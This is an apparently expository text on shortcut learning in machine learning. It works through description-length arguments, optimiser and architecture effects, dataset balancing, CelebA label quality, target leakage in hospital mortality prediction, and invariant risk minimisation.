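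Those totals pay for the labels and the network together. To estimate the network's share, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost under the final network $p_N$:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) \Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before number $i$. On a plot of the loss on new examples against the number of training examples, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss averages half a bit above its final level for the first 200 examples and is flat after that, the rule costs 100 bits. If the same decline takes 4,000 examples, the rule costs 2,000. So a simple rule, in this sense, is one that the network learns from few examples.

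A large network doesn't automatically score high on this measure. If the labels are random, the loss on new examples never falls below its starting level, so the area is zero. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) define a similar measure that subtracts the final network's loss on fresh test examples, and they use toy models to explain why random labels give a value near zero.

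*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives two reasons why the subtraction is a heuristic. First, both quantities are upper limits on the true description lengths, so subtracting one from the other need not give an upper or lower limit on the true difference. Second, the argument shows only that a short program for the network exists, and that program might take impractically long to run. A stricter method typically gives values several times smaller, although the two methods mostly rank datasets the same way by how much structure they contain to learn.

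Yang, Shi and colleagues gave the heuristic firmer theoretical support in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026). They proved that, on average, the subtraction gives at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the weights the same training procedure would tend to produce from those inputs. The proof requires that the network fit its training labels nearly perfectly, but not memorise them so strongly that the weights nearly reveal them. Nobody can check the second condition directly for a real network. In their CIFAR-100 runs, the subtraction gave negative values, which make no sense as description lengths, for three networks that badly underfitted the data.

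Errors in estimating the complexity of rules affect the choice between features less when every rule's complexity is overstated by the same factor. If the method overstates them all threefold, it still predicts the right rules in the right order, but the actual switches between rules happen at a third of the predicted number of examples. If it overstates some more than others, it might miss a rule that should be preferred over some range of training set sizes.

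### Three rules and two crossing points

Suppose a network could learn any of three rules (the numbers are invented). The shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.4 extra bits to encode each label. The determinant takes 2,000 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits per label. The third rule combines many details specific to the training environments, takes 20,000 bits to describe and needs no extra bits. If the labels are split evenly between yes and no and the third rule predicts them perfectly, the shortcut is right about 92% of the time and the determinant about 98.7%.

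| Rule | Cost at N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: 100 + 0.4N | **500** | 4,100 | 40,100 | 400,100 |
| Determinant: 2,000 + 0.1N | 2,100 | **3,000** | **12,000** | 102,000 |
| Environment-specific rule: 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | **20,000** |

The determinant overtakes the shortcut where their costs are equal:

$$100 + 0.4N = 2{,}000 + 0.1N \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{1{,}900}{0.3} \approx 6{,}300.$$

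The environment-specific rule overtakes the determinant at

$$2{,}000 + 0.1N = 20{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{18{,}000}{0.1} = 180{,}000.$$

So the determinant has the lowest cost between about 6,300 and 180,000 examples. In general, each crossing point is the difference in description length divided by the difference in wasted bits per label:

$$N_{\min} = \frac{L_{\text{det}} - L_{\text{short}}}{k_{\text{short}} - k_{\text{det}}}, \qquad N_{\max} = \frac{L_{\text{env}} - L_{\text{det}}}{k_{\text{det}} - k_{\text{env}}}.$$

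There may be no number of examples at which the learner prefers the determinant. At 49,750 examples, the shortcut and the environment-specific rule each require a total of 20,000 bits. If describing the determinant took more than 15,025 bits, its total there would exceed 20,000, and the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment-specific rule.

The lower crossing point matches the familiar advice to collect more data, but the kind of data also matters. If better sampling made the shortcut less reliable, so that it wasted 0.8 bits per label, the determinant would win from about 2,700 examples instead of 6,300. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, where a network learns from other data first, can help by reducing the bits needed to learn the determinant. If the determinant took 500 bits instead of 2,000, it would win from about 1,300 examples. But pretraining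 can also reduce the bits needed to learn the environment-specific rule. If that rule took 5,000 bits, the determinant would stop winning at 45,000 examples instead of 180,000.

The upper crossing point is less intuitive because it means more data can make a network less reliable in new conditions. A network trained on 500,000 examples would learn the environment-specific rule, while one trained on a random fifth of them would learn the determinant. Marty and colleagues describe limiting the data as a form of regularisation. To use it, a developer would need to know roughly where the window ends, which is hard to estimate without already knowing the determinant.

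### When the amount of data makes no difference

If the determinant is the simplest rule and also predicts the labels perfectly, a preference for simple rules favours it however much training data there is. This is the case for the red 3s and green 7s when the task is to name the colour. A training method that penalises reliance on the simplest feature can then only hurt, because every rule it could push the network towards is more complicated and none fits better.

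In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical analysis of the case where several rules fit the training data equally well and the intended one is simpler than all the others by a fixed margin. Training with a penalty on complexity then recovers the intended rule, and its extra error in the new conditions shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples. As motivation, they trained an image generator on four of the eight combinations of circle size, colour and background, and it still produced good images of the other four.

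They then trained small networks to copy three numbers from input to output. Networks that copied correctly near the four training combinations but not near the other four had larger weights than a network that copied everywhere. This supports the assumption for copying but doesn't show how often it holds for other tasks, and the theorem is useful only when we know the assumption holds.

Now suppose the task is to name the digit, and colour, the simpler feature, again predicts the label perfectly in the training data. Describing the shortcut takes 100 bits and describing the determinant takes 2,000, and neither needs extra bits to correct the labels. The gap is 1,900 bits whether there are a thousand examples or a billion, so more of the same data will never make the formula favour the determinant. The formula has no term for the task, so the bit counts are the same as when the task is to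 name the colour.

Conflicting examples change this because they make the shortcut's total bits grow with the number of training examples. In the example with two binary features, suppose the determinant A takes 2,000 bits and the proxy B takes 100. The table gives the number of training examples needed before A takes fewer bits in total.

| Share of examples where B agrees with A | Bits wasted per label by B | Examples needed before A wins |
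|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | about 4,100 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 23,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 167,000 |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

More data also doesn't help when the shortcut is both simpler and more predictive than the determinant. In the original coloured MNIST, which has flipped labels, the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in training and the colour about 85%, if the two training environments are the same size. Knowing the digit leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label and knowing the colour leaves about 0.61, so a preference for simple features favours the colour over the digit alone at every sample size.

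### Testing the prediction on digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch features where the formula predicts. The network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The images came from two environments. In one, digits labelled 1 were red and digits labelled 0 were green, and in the other the colours were reversed. Colour alone predicts the label fairly well when one environment supplies most of the images, but not at all when both supply the same number.

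The watermark is a column of 32 black or white pixels, drawn from a separate bank of random patterns for each environment. A network that memorises the banks can tell which environment an image came from. The environment and the colour together determine the label exactly, including flipped labels, which can't be predicted from the digit's shape.

To estimate a feature's description length, the researchers shuffled all the other features, trained networks on increasing amounts of the shuffled data, and computed the prequential cost. They included partly trained networks as candidates, since a network might learn only the rough geometry of the digits. Separately, they trained ordinary networks on unshuffled datasets of many sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switch was the dataset size at which the drop for one feature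 overtook the drop for the other.

In one setup, colour matched the label 75% of the time and the digit always matched it. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit when they had more. In another setup, the environments were equally common, 15% of the labels were flipped, and each bank held 50 patterns. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones, as expected from the upper crossing point. Networks switched from colour to the digit with fewer examples when the colour was less reliable, and from the digit to the watermark with more examples when the banks held more patterns.

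Marty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points across all the settings they tried, which is strong evidence that the formula describes this benchmark. But they used simple images and networks with only two hidden layers, because each point on a prequential curve requires training a network from scratch. The candidate rules each used a separate set of features, whereas the trained networks shifted gradually and mixed features near a switch. Real tasks often have several features that each predict part of the label, and the researchers leave those tasks for future work.

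To predict which feature a network will use, someone also has to identify each feature and be able to shuffle the others to measure it separately, and by then they could just test which feature the network uses. So the account is more useful for understanding why more data did or didn't help than for diagnosing an unfamiliar dataset.

Description length can also leave out a feature's scale, which can affect what a model learns. In the linear data that Puli and colleagues built, the proxy and the determinant take equally many bits to name, and the determinant fits better. An ideal compressor would use the determinant at any sample size, but the trained model mostly relied on the proxy, which had the larger scale. Prequential coding can partly reflect scale because it measures how many bits a particular learner needs to encode the labels. It is unclear whether it would have predicted that model's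 behaviour, since Marty and colleagues did not test such data.

### SGD, Muon and the brightness of a pixel

The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the weights, also affects which features a model learns. *Stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, steps along the gradient computed from a small random batch. Muon, a newer optimiser, splits the update for each weight matrix into independent directions and makes them equally strong, so a direction that the data only weakly supports grows as fast as a dominant one.

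Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared gradient descent with Muon in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. In theory, gradient descent on a two-layer linear network learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. To see how this affects shortcuts, they added one lit pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit, so that the digit's shape and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. They tested small image networks on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel for a different digit.

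At the standard pixel brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. On the mismatched images, the SGD network mostly followed the digit, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD. They suggest that SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which is the digit when the pixel is dim and the pixel when it is bright, while Muon learns both together. On this account, learning both hurts when the pixel is dim and helps when it is bright. They found the same reversal when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

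Making the pixel brighter makes it easier to extract, as the scale factor does for features in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues. It doesn't change how well the pixel predicts the label or how many words it takes to state the rule. So whether a feature is simple depends on the optimiser and on how the data is presented. The comparison uses peak accuracy, which overstates how well both optimisers would do in practice, because a developer without pixel-free images wouldn't know when to stop training.

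*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) put a small coloured patch in the corner of MNIST images, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, and swapped the colours for testing. A two-layer network got 66.6% of the test images right when trained with SGD and 86% when trained with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The patch was probably a strong signal, since it was a block of saturated colour. If so, the result fits the bright-pixel half of the Muon comparison. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam, like Muon, can also do worse than SGD, so this result doesn't show that SGD is always worse when there are shortcuts.

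They also looked at tasks where the simple solution is the one that generalises. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. The training steps were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test was a step of −2. The network trained with SGD handled −2 nearly as well as 2, but the one trained with Muon did not, apparently because it had learned the steps more separately. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers added standard components, such as layer normalisation, or switched to the usual cross-entropy loss, so the result is weak evidence about transformers of the size people deploy.

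### Tasks that need a more complicated rule

Architecture can also shift the preference. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function, the curve that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Most networks use ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, or a similar function. The researchers instead learned a curve for each dataset. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve so that newly trained networks did better on held-out data.

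For classifying images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar collections, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU. The researchers who ran the search think these functions fit image tasks well because people found them by trial and error on such tasks.

When the same networks had to predict the class number as a quantity, so that a 7 should produce an output near 7, accuracy on the same images was lower, and the learned curves now clearly helped. They also produced more complex functions, meaning that the network's output varied more along a straight line between two training images. On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as spreadsheets of dates and categories, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap. The best level of complexity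 differed from one table to another, so a more complex model isn't always better.

They also used collages of digits and photographs like those of Shah and colleagues, but with ten classes. A ReLU network again relied on the digit, and its accuracy on the photograph was at chance (10%). The researchers then learned two curves, one tuned on validation images where only the photograph was informative and the other on images where only the digit was. Each curve made the network rely more on the half it was tuned for, which shows that gradient descent alone doesn't determine the preference. But someone first had to decide which half mattered and build validation images to match. Even then, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simple features.

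These experiments mostly used small, fully connected networks. A follow-up paper, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), applied the same idea to transformers. The specialised versions did much better on small algorithmic tasks, learning four-digit addition, for example, in a half to a third of the usual training steps. But a design tuned for one such task rarely helped on another, and many did worse than the standard transformer. On English text and code, the gains were small but carried over between datasets much better.

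## Judging from the task whether one simple feature could be enough

The formula that weighs a rule's complexity against its errors has no term for the task, so a person has to judge whether the simple feature is the right one, and can often make a reasonable guess before training anything. One simple feature could easily be enough to name the colour of some ink, but it probably isn't enough to judge whether a film review is favourable. Two groups of researchers have used cases like the film review to argue more generally for distrusting simple features, one starting from how hard a problem is and the other from how language works.

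### Simple answers to hard problems

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) argues that when a very simple rule seems to solve a hard problem such as vision, it probably relies on something superficial that happens to go with the label in the data at hand. Evolution took millions of years to produce brains that can see well, and engineers have worked on the same problems for decades. If a trivial rule were enough, someone would probably have found it by now.

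They also assume that all shortcuts are simple. That is too strong, since the watermark from a large bank of patterns was a complicated proxy. Even if every shortcut were simple, a simple feature could still determine the label. The premise about difficulty matters more, and whether it is true varies from task to task. Recognising any object in any scene is hard, but telling lemons from limes on a conveyor belt is not, so a rule about colour deserves no special suspicion there. Dagaev and colleagues would probably agree, since they favour simple solutions in general and are suspicious of them only for difficult problems that have resisted solution.

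They turn the argument into a test by training two networks on the same data, one large and one too small to learn anything but superficial rules. If the small network does nearly as well as the large one, the data may contain a shortcut that both have learned. They tried this on MNIST and on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 categories. They also made a version of each dataset with an added shortcut, giving the digits telltale colours and each category of photographs its own artificial texture. The table shows accuracy on test images of the same kind as the training images.

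| Data | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Coloured digits | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary photographs | 8.5% | 41.4% |
| Photographs with a texture for each category | 70.1% | 88.0% |

Both large networks had learned the shortcut. The one trained on coloured digits got only 38.4% of ordinary digits right, and the one trained on textured photographs got 0.5% of ordinary photographs right, which is chance. The warning is clear for the photographs, because a one-layer network would not be expected to sort them into 200 categories with 70% accuracy. It is weaker for the digits, because a developer who had only the coloured digits would see a gap of 2.9 points, and would need to know that ordinary digits produce a gap of 8.8 points to find that odd. The warning would also appear if the task were to name the colour or the texture, but it would then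 be a false alarm.

The same small network can steer the training of the large one. For each training image, the small network gives the correct label some probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$, and the large network's loss on that image gets the weight

$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

divided by the sum of the weights in the batch. An image that the small network gets right with 99% confidence then counts a fortieth as much as one it gets right with 60% confidence.

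To test this, Dagaev and colleagues made 45 two-class problems, one for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, and added a shortcut to 30% of the training images, either a line of three red or blue pixels in the corner or a faint noise pattern. After ordinary training, the large networks did badly on images with the other class's shortcut. After weighted training, they did about equally well on images with the right shortcut, the wrong one or none. A simple classifier using the small network's weights for the coloured line could tell images with the line from those without it 91.5% of the time. With weights from a second large network, it was right 70% of the time, the same as if it had labelled every image as having no line.

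The method helped less on easy pairs, such as frogs and ships, perhaps because the small network could learn the real difference between them, so useful images got less weight. Dagaev and colleagues say that no simple procedure exists for choosing the size of the small network, and that the choice depends on one's beliefs about the problem. The method needs a determinant too complicated for the small network to learn, but whether the determinant is that complicated is what the developer is trying to find out. The method also needs images without the shortcut. If every image had an equally easy shortcut, all the weights would be about equally small, and dividing them by the batch total would cancel the reduction.

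### When every single word is suspect

*Competency Problems* argues from the way language works. Any word can appear in a context that reverses its contribution, through negation, sarcasm or metaphor. A competent reader knows this and doesn't decide that a review is favourable merely because it contains "amazing". So a dataset that is supposed to test understanding shouldn't let a model succeed by looking at words one at a time. With two labels, the formal condition is

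$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } i,$$

where $x_i$ says whether, for instance, a particular word is present. With more labels, each must be equally likely given the word. A task that meets the condition, such as the exclusive-or rule, is a *competency problem*.

*Competency Problems* explicitly limits this condition to tests of understanding. If the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately, the link between "amazing" and praise is useful. It becomes a fault when the goal is to build a machine that understands how people express opinions.

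Real datasets don't meet the condition, and a small model of data collection explains why. Suppose that reviews containing "amazing" are half favourable and half unfavourable. The person collecting them finds the unfavourable ones a little odd and throws each of them out with probability $r$, drawing another review instead. For every favourable review that stays, $1 - r$ unfavourable ones stay, so the share of favourable reviews among those with the word becomes

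$$p_b(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

This is 0.5 when $r = 0$ and 1 when $r = 1$. This process is a plausible first approximation of how priming and habit affect the result, though people don't actually build datasets this way.

The formula contains no sample size, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias where it was. What changes is how easily one can detect it. The usual test compares the observed share $\hat{p}$ with 0.5 and divides by the expected sampling error for the $n$ reviews that contain the word:

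$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}.$$

Take $r = 0.1$, so that 52.6% of the reviews with the word are favourable.

| Reviews containing the word | Expected z |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 |

A strict test that corrects for a vocabulary of 28,000 words requires a z of about 5, so it detects this bias at around 9,000 reviews. Knowing the word saves about 0.002 bits per review that contains it, so a network starts to gain from a rule that takes 100 bits to describe after about 50,000 such reviews. Larger datasets therefore have more usable artefacts, even if their creators were no more careless.

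*Competency Problems* applies the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs whose labels say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Very many words fail the test. Some are obvious, such as "nobody" for contradiction, but others are common words that lean only slightly toward a label, such as "for" and "to" toward neutral. Far fewer words fail in a random 24% of the collection than in the whole, as the calculation predicts.

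Models pick up these leanings. When a language model trained on SNLI was given single words as input, its probability for a label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. The difference was only 2.2 points for a model trained on a similar task with about a hundredth of the data. One-word inputs are very unnatural, though, so the experiment may not show how the models treat these words in a sentence.

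The same work includes an exception to its claim that every such correlation is spurious. In "we ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs with the verb, while in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs with the noun. But for some combinations of verb and preposition, the answer is nearly fixed. A phrase with "of" after "have" almost never belongs with the verb, except in archaic or idiosyncratic English. These correlations aren't artefacts, according to a footnote. So even in language, a simple feature can determine the label, and someone who knows the language has to judge when it does.

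### How far to balance the data

If single words predict the label too well, the dataset can be balanced until they don't, for example by editing existing examples. According to *Competency Problems*, if the edits are independent, the only practical way to remove the bias is to make edits that change the label half the time. In a set of yes/no questions, the edits changed the label a little under half the time for the typical word, and nearly all the single-word biases disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the biases were about as strong as before.

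Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that there is a good point at which to stop balancing. Their first example has four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies the single-word condition. A model can still get all four phrases right by memorising pairs of words. It then labels "not very good" positive, because the phrase contains "very good", and has no basis for labelling "good" alone. If the pairs were balanced too, a model could memorise triples, and so on.

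If the longest document has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ features leaves nothing to learn. In the exclusive-or example, balancing the pairs of inputs means adding each input again with the opposite label, and then nothing predicts the label. Balancing single words isn't necessarily a mistake, but the argument against letting single words predict the label gives no reason to stop at single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing at any level between single words and all combinations removes the artefacts and keeps the meaning.

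They also think some of the correlations are worth keeping. People leave most of the context unsaid, so a reader needs default assumptions, such as that a person who gets a gift is usually pleased, or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These defaults have exceptions, but a model trained on a dataset that represented defaults and exceptions equally would have no sensible guess when the text doesn't specify. They exclude stereotypes about gender or race, where the developer has a reason not to want the default.

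The problem with defaults is that models use them when they should abstain. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could come from a delighted or a disappointed viewer. The classifier labeled it "positive" with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" or "surprise". Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather let a model abstain in such cases than remove the words' associations from the data. This is only one example, but their proposal fits it, since the association is a sound default and the error is in the model's confidence.

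### Informative features and influential ones

Eisenstein shows that the single-word condition and the causal idea of a spurious feature are different requirements. Under the causal idea, a feature is spurious if changing it and leaving the rest of the input alone would not change the label, a property called *counterfactual invariance*. He uses a small artificial grammar whose sentences have a topic, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was great".

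Suppose half the sentences are about pizza and half about sushi, and 80% of the pizza sentences are favourable but only 20% of the sushi sentences are. "Pizza" is then highly informative, so it violates the single-word condition. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes whether a given sentence is favourable, so the word has no influence on the label and is a classic shortcut.

The reverse also happens. Let "was great", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" be equally common. The verb alone and the adjective alone say nothing about the label, so the data satisfy the single-word condition. Yet changing either one reverses the label, and a model that ignored them would be useless. (This is exclusive-or again.)

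A dataset satisfies the single-word condition only if its topics, rate of negation and balance of adjectives all come out exactly even, and a richer grammar adds more such requirements. Almost no natural collection of text will meet them all, so a violation by itself is weak evidence of a problem. Eisenstein suggests concentrating on features that are informative about the label but could be changed without affecting it. Actors' names in film reviews are a good example, since a famous name may accompany praise but isn't itself praise. "Amazing" is also informative, but changing it often does change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction based on how necessary a feature is for the label, and finds that features that do affect the label are more common in language tasks.

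### A label that names one visible feature

Neither argument for suspicion applies to judging whether someone's hair is blond. People can tell at a glance, and the label names a single visible property that context cannot reverse. Puli and colleagues call such tasks *perception tasks* and include CelebA's hair-colour labels among their examples.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made this task a standard test of shortcut learning, with gender as the proxy and 162,770 training portraits. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts.

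| | Blond | Not blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | 24.2% |
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | 2.0% |

Gender is a weak proxy for blond hair by most measures. Most of the women aren't blond, and neither are most of the men, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. That guess is right 85% of the time, the same as the best guess without knowing the gender. Knowing the gender removes only about 0.08 of the 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label.

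Networks still use the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 in the ordinary way and measured its accuracy in each of the four groups. Its test accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% in the worst group. Its training accuracy was 99.9% even in its worst group, so it had apparently memorised the exceptions, as the linear model did in the data that Puli and colleagues built.

So the network failed even though a single feature that people find simple determines the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, consider gender arguably the most complex proxy in the datasets they tested. If that is right, a developer who discouraged the network from using its simplest feature might make it rely less on the hair and more on the face.

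Hair colour doesn't perfectly determine the recorded labels, though. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the portraits. The two disagreed about blond hair on 101 of them, compared with 23 for gender and 3 for eyeglasses. The original labels for blond hair also contradict each other in 112 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection. Some hair is between blond and brown, and the lighting in a photograph can make it look like either.

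If those errors are random, hair colour is still sufficient. But if the annotators were more likely to call a borderline shade blond on a woman than on a man, gender would also help to predict the label, and hair colour would be only partially informative. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, because the only published detail about the process is that a professional labelling company did the work.

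### A perfect predictor from after the event

It is also possible to be too trusting of a simple feature. *Target leakage* occurs when the training data contain a feature that reveals the outcome but will not be available when the system has to predict it. Such a feature looks ideal for determining the label because it may be simple, nearly perfect, and just as accurate on held-out records as on the training records.

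In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients would die during their hospital stay, using only the diagnostic codes for each admission. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston, and covered 422,534 admissions, about 2% of which ended in death. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, reached an AUROC of 0.976, which means that it ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 97.6% of the time. Published models that also used many other parts of the patients' records did worse.

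The hospital finalises these codes only after the patient leaves, so a doctor who wants a forecast on the first day has none of them. The strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care, and a forecast is no use once brain death has been recorded. Ramadan and colleagues split the admissions by date and kept patients from the training set out of the test set, but the score was still high because the test records contained the same late codes.

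Some leaks are less obvious. One model relied heavily on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that clinicians record minor problems mainly when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code would signal survival. Of 92 well-cited studies that predicted events within the same admission from this database or its predecessor, 37 used the diagnostic codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it.

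Suspicion of simple answers would have helped here, because predicting death in hospital is hard and a logistic regression on codes had no obvious reason to beat models with far more information. But leaks don't always produce such surprising scores. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure within a year with an AUROC of 0.870, which is good but believable. Five of its six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure, so the model was probably finding people who already had the condition but whose records didn't yet mention it.

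Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues also predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, with and without a record of mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after a patient has entered. Without the ventilation record, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of predicted admissions that happened fell from 49% to 17%. They conclude that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that finding it requires knowing the order in which the inputs and the outcome occur. A suspicious score is a reason to look for a leak, but it could also come from a very good predictor.

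Being a consequence of the outcome is a useful sign of a leaking feature when the task is to forecast, but it is too strict a test for diagnosis. The shadow that pneumonia casts on an X-ray is a consequence of the disease, and a diagnostic system should use it because it is there when the system has to answer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes leaks that are harder to spot. If the records of patients with sepsis run from admission to the onset of sepsis, and everyone else's run to discharge, then the time since admission reveals the label. A record that doctors started antibiotics for suspected sepsis has a similar effect.

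*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) is the main survey of the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and they consider this a lower bound because the code hadn't been checked for most of the reports. In their own case study, they reviewed papers claiming that complex models beat logistic regression at predicting civil wars, and all of these failed to reproduce because of leakage. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers.

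Most of these cases don't involve the choice of feature. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, many of which involve mixing training and test data. Only seven of the 41 reports on the later list mention illegitimate features, the type that matters here. This is the only type they don't subdivide, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and takes domain knowledge to judge. They also count the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals as leakage, under biased sampling of the test data, so the border between a leak and a shortcut isn't sharp.

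### Who assigned the label, from what, and when

You can settle many of these cases without training a model by asking who assigned the label, what information they had, and whether the feature was available when they assigned it and will be available when the system has to answer.

When annotators label inputs by following an instruction, the instruction often names the feature that determines the label, as "Mark the people with blond hair" does. "Say whether the reviewer liked the film" names no such feature, so a single word that predicts the answer nearly perfectly should make the developer suspect a shortcut. As Eisenstein notes, a label may record the opinion a writer held before writing the text or the opinion an annotator inferred from reading it. An annotator has only the text to go on, so the text should contain whatever determined the label. A writer's own star rating may depend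 on things the review never mentions. In that case, no feature of the text fully determines the rating, and a proxy such as the film's genre can carry information that the words don't.

It also matters whether the model will receive everything the labeller saw. In an audit by Wu and colleagues, 55.8% of the CelebA portraits labelled as showing a necklace didn't show one. The auditors looked at cropped faces, and they think the labelling company may have looked at the full photographs. If so, a network given the cropped faces can't see the necklaces behind many of those labels, so it can only do well on them by using proxies.

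Sometimes a formula assigns the label. *Label leakage unmasked* examines public datasets for autism screening in which a rule computes the label from a questionnaire. A model that is given the questionnaire answers only has to reconstruct the rule. The answers determine the recorded label, but they may not determine whether a person is autistic, and a model's high score on these data doesn't show whether they do.

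Comparing a feature with the task can also rule the feature out. A patient's identification number is not a basis for diagnosing cancer, but Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues point out that patients from the same hospital often have similar numbers, so a model trained on data from several hospitals can learn which numbers come from a cancer hospital.

Timing needs the most care, because the dates in a record can mislead. Hospital data often include a flag that marks conditions present on admission, but coders add it after they have assigned the diagnosis codes, so it isn't a safe way to choose diagnoses for an early forecast. Ramadan and colleagues recommend deciding when the prediction will be made before choosing any inputs, then asking clinicians and the people who run the database when each input became known. They generally recommend trusting only the time at which the system stored an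 entry.

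## Checking whether data from several sources can settle the matter

When the task leaves open which feature determines the label, data from several hospitals, cameras or years can sometimes show which one does. Researchers then rely on the *invariance principle*: the determinant predicts the label in the same way in every environment, while a proxy's relation to the label varies. For example, cows may nearly all stand on grass in photographs from Alpine farms and mostly on streets in photographs from Indian cities, but they have much the same shape in both.

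### One forecast for every source

In the original coloured MNIST, with its randomly flipped labels, ink colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, but the invariance principle still selects the digit. The table gives the best estimate of the probability that the label is 1, given what one knows about the image.

| What one knows | Ink matches label 80% of the time | Ink matches label 90% of the time |
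|---|---|---|
| The digit is 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The ink points to 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The digit is 5 to 9 and the ink points to 0 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Only the digit predicts the label in the same way in both environments. A network that used the ink, alone or with the digit, would need a different rule in each environment.

*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, turns this into a training method. It divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into an answer. If a single $w$ has the lowest possible risk in every training environment at once, then $\Phi$ *elicits an invariant predictor*, namely the combination $w \circ \Phi$. IRM looks for the most accurate model of this kind:

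$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. Without the constraint, this is ERM with equal weight on each environment.

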